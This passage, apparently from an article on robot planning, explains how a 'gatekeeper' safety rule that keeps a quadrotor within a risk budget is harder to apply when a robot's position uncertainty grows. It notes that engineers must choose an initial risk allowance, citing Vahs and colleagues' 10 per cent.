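Applying the gatekeeper rule to position would take some work. Once a quadrotor has measured its drag, the range of possible values stays narrow, and the proof that the mission stays within its risk budget relies on this. But after a position fix, a robot becomes less certain of its position as it drives, so its backup plan can become riskier. A robot that starts lost may have no safe backup plan to the goal. The engineer still has to decide how much risk the robot may take on its first move to get a fix, as Vahs and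 colleagues did when they allowed 10 per cent.
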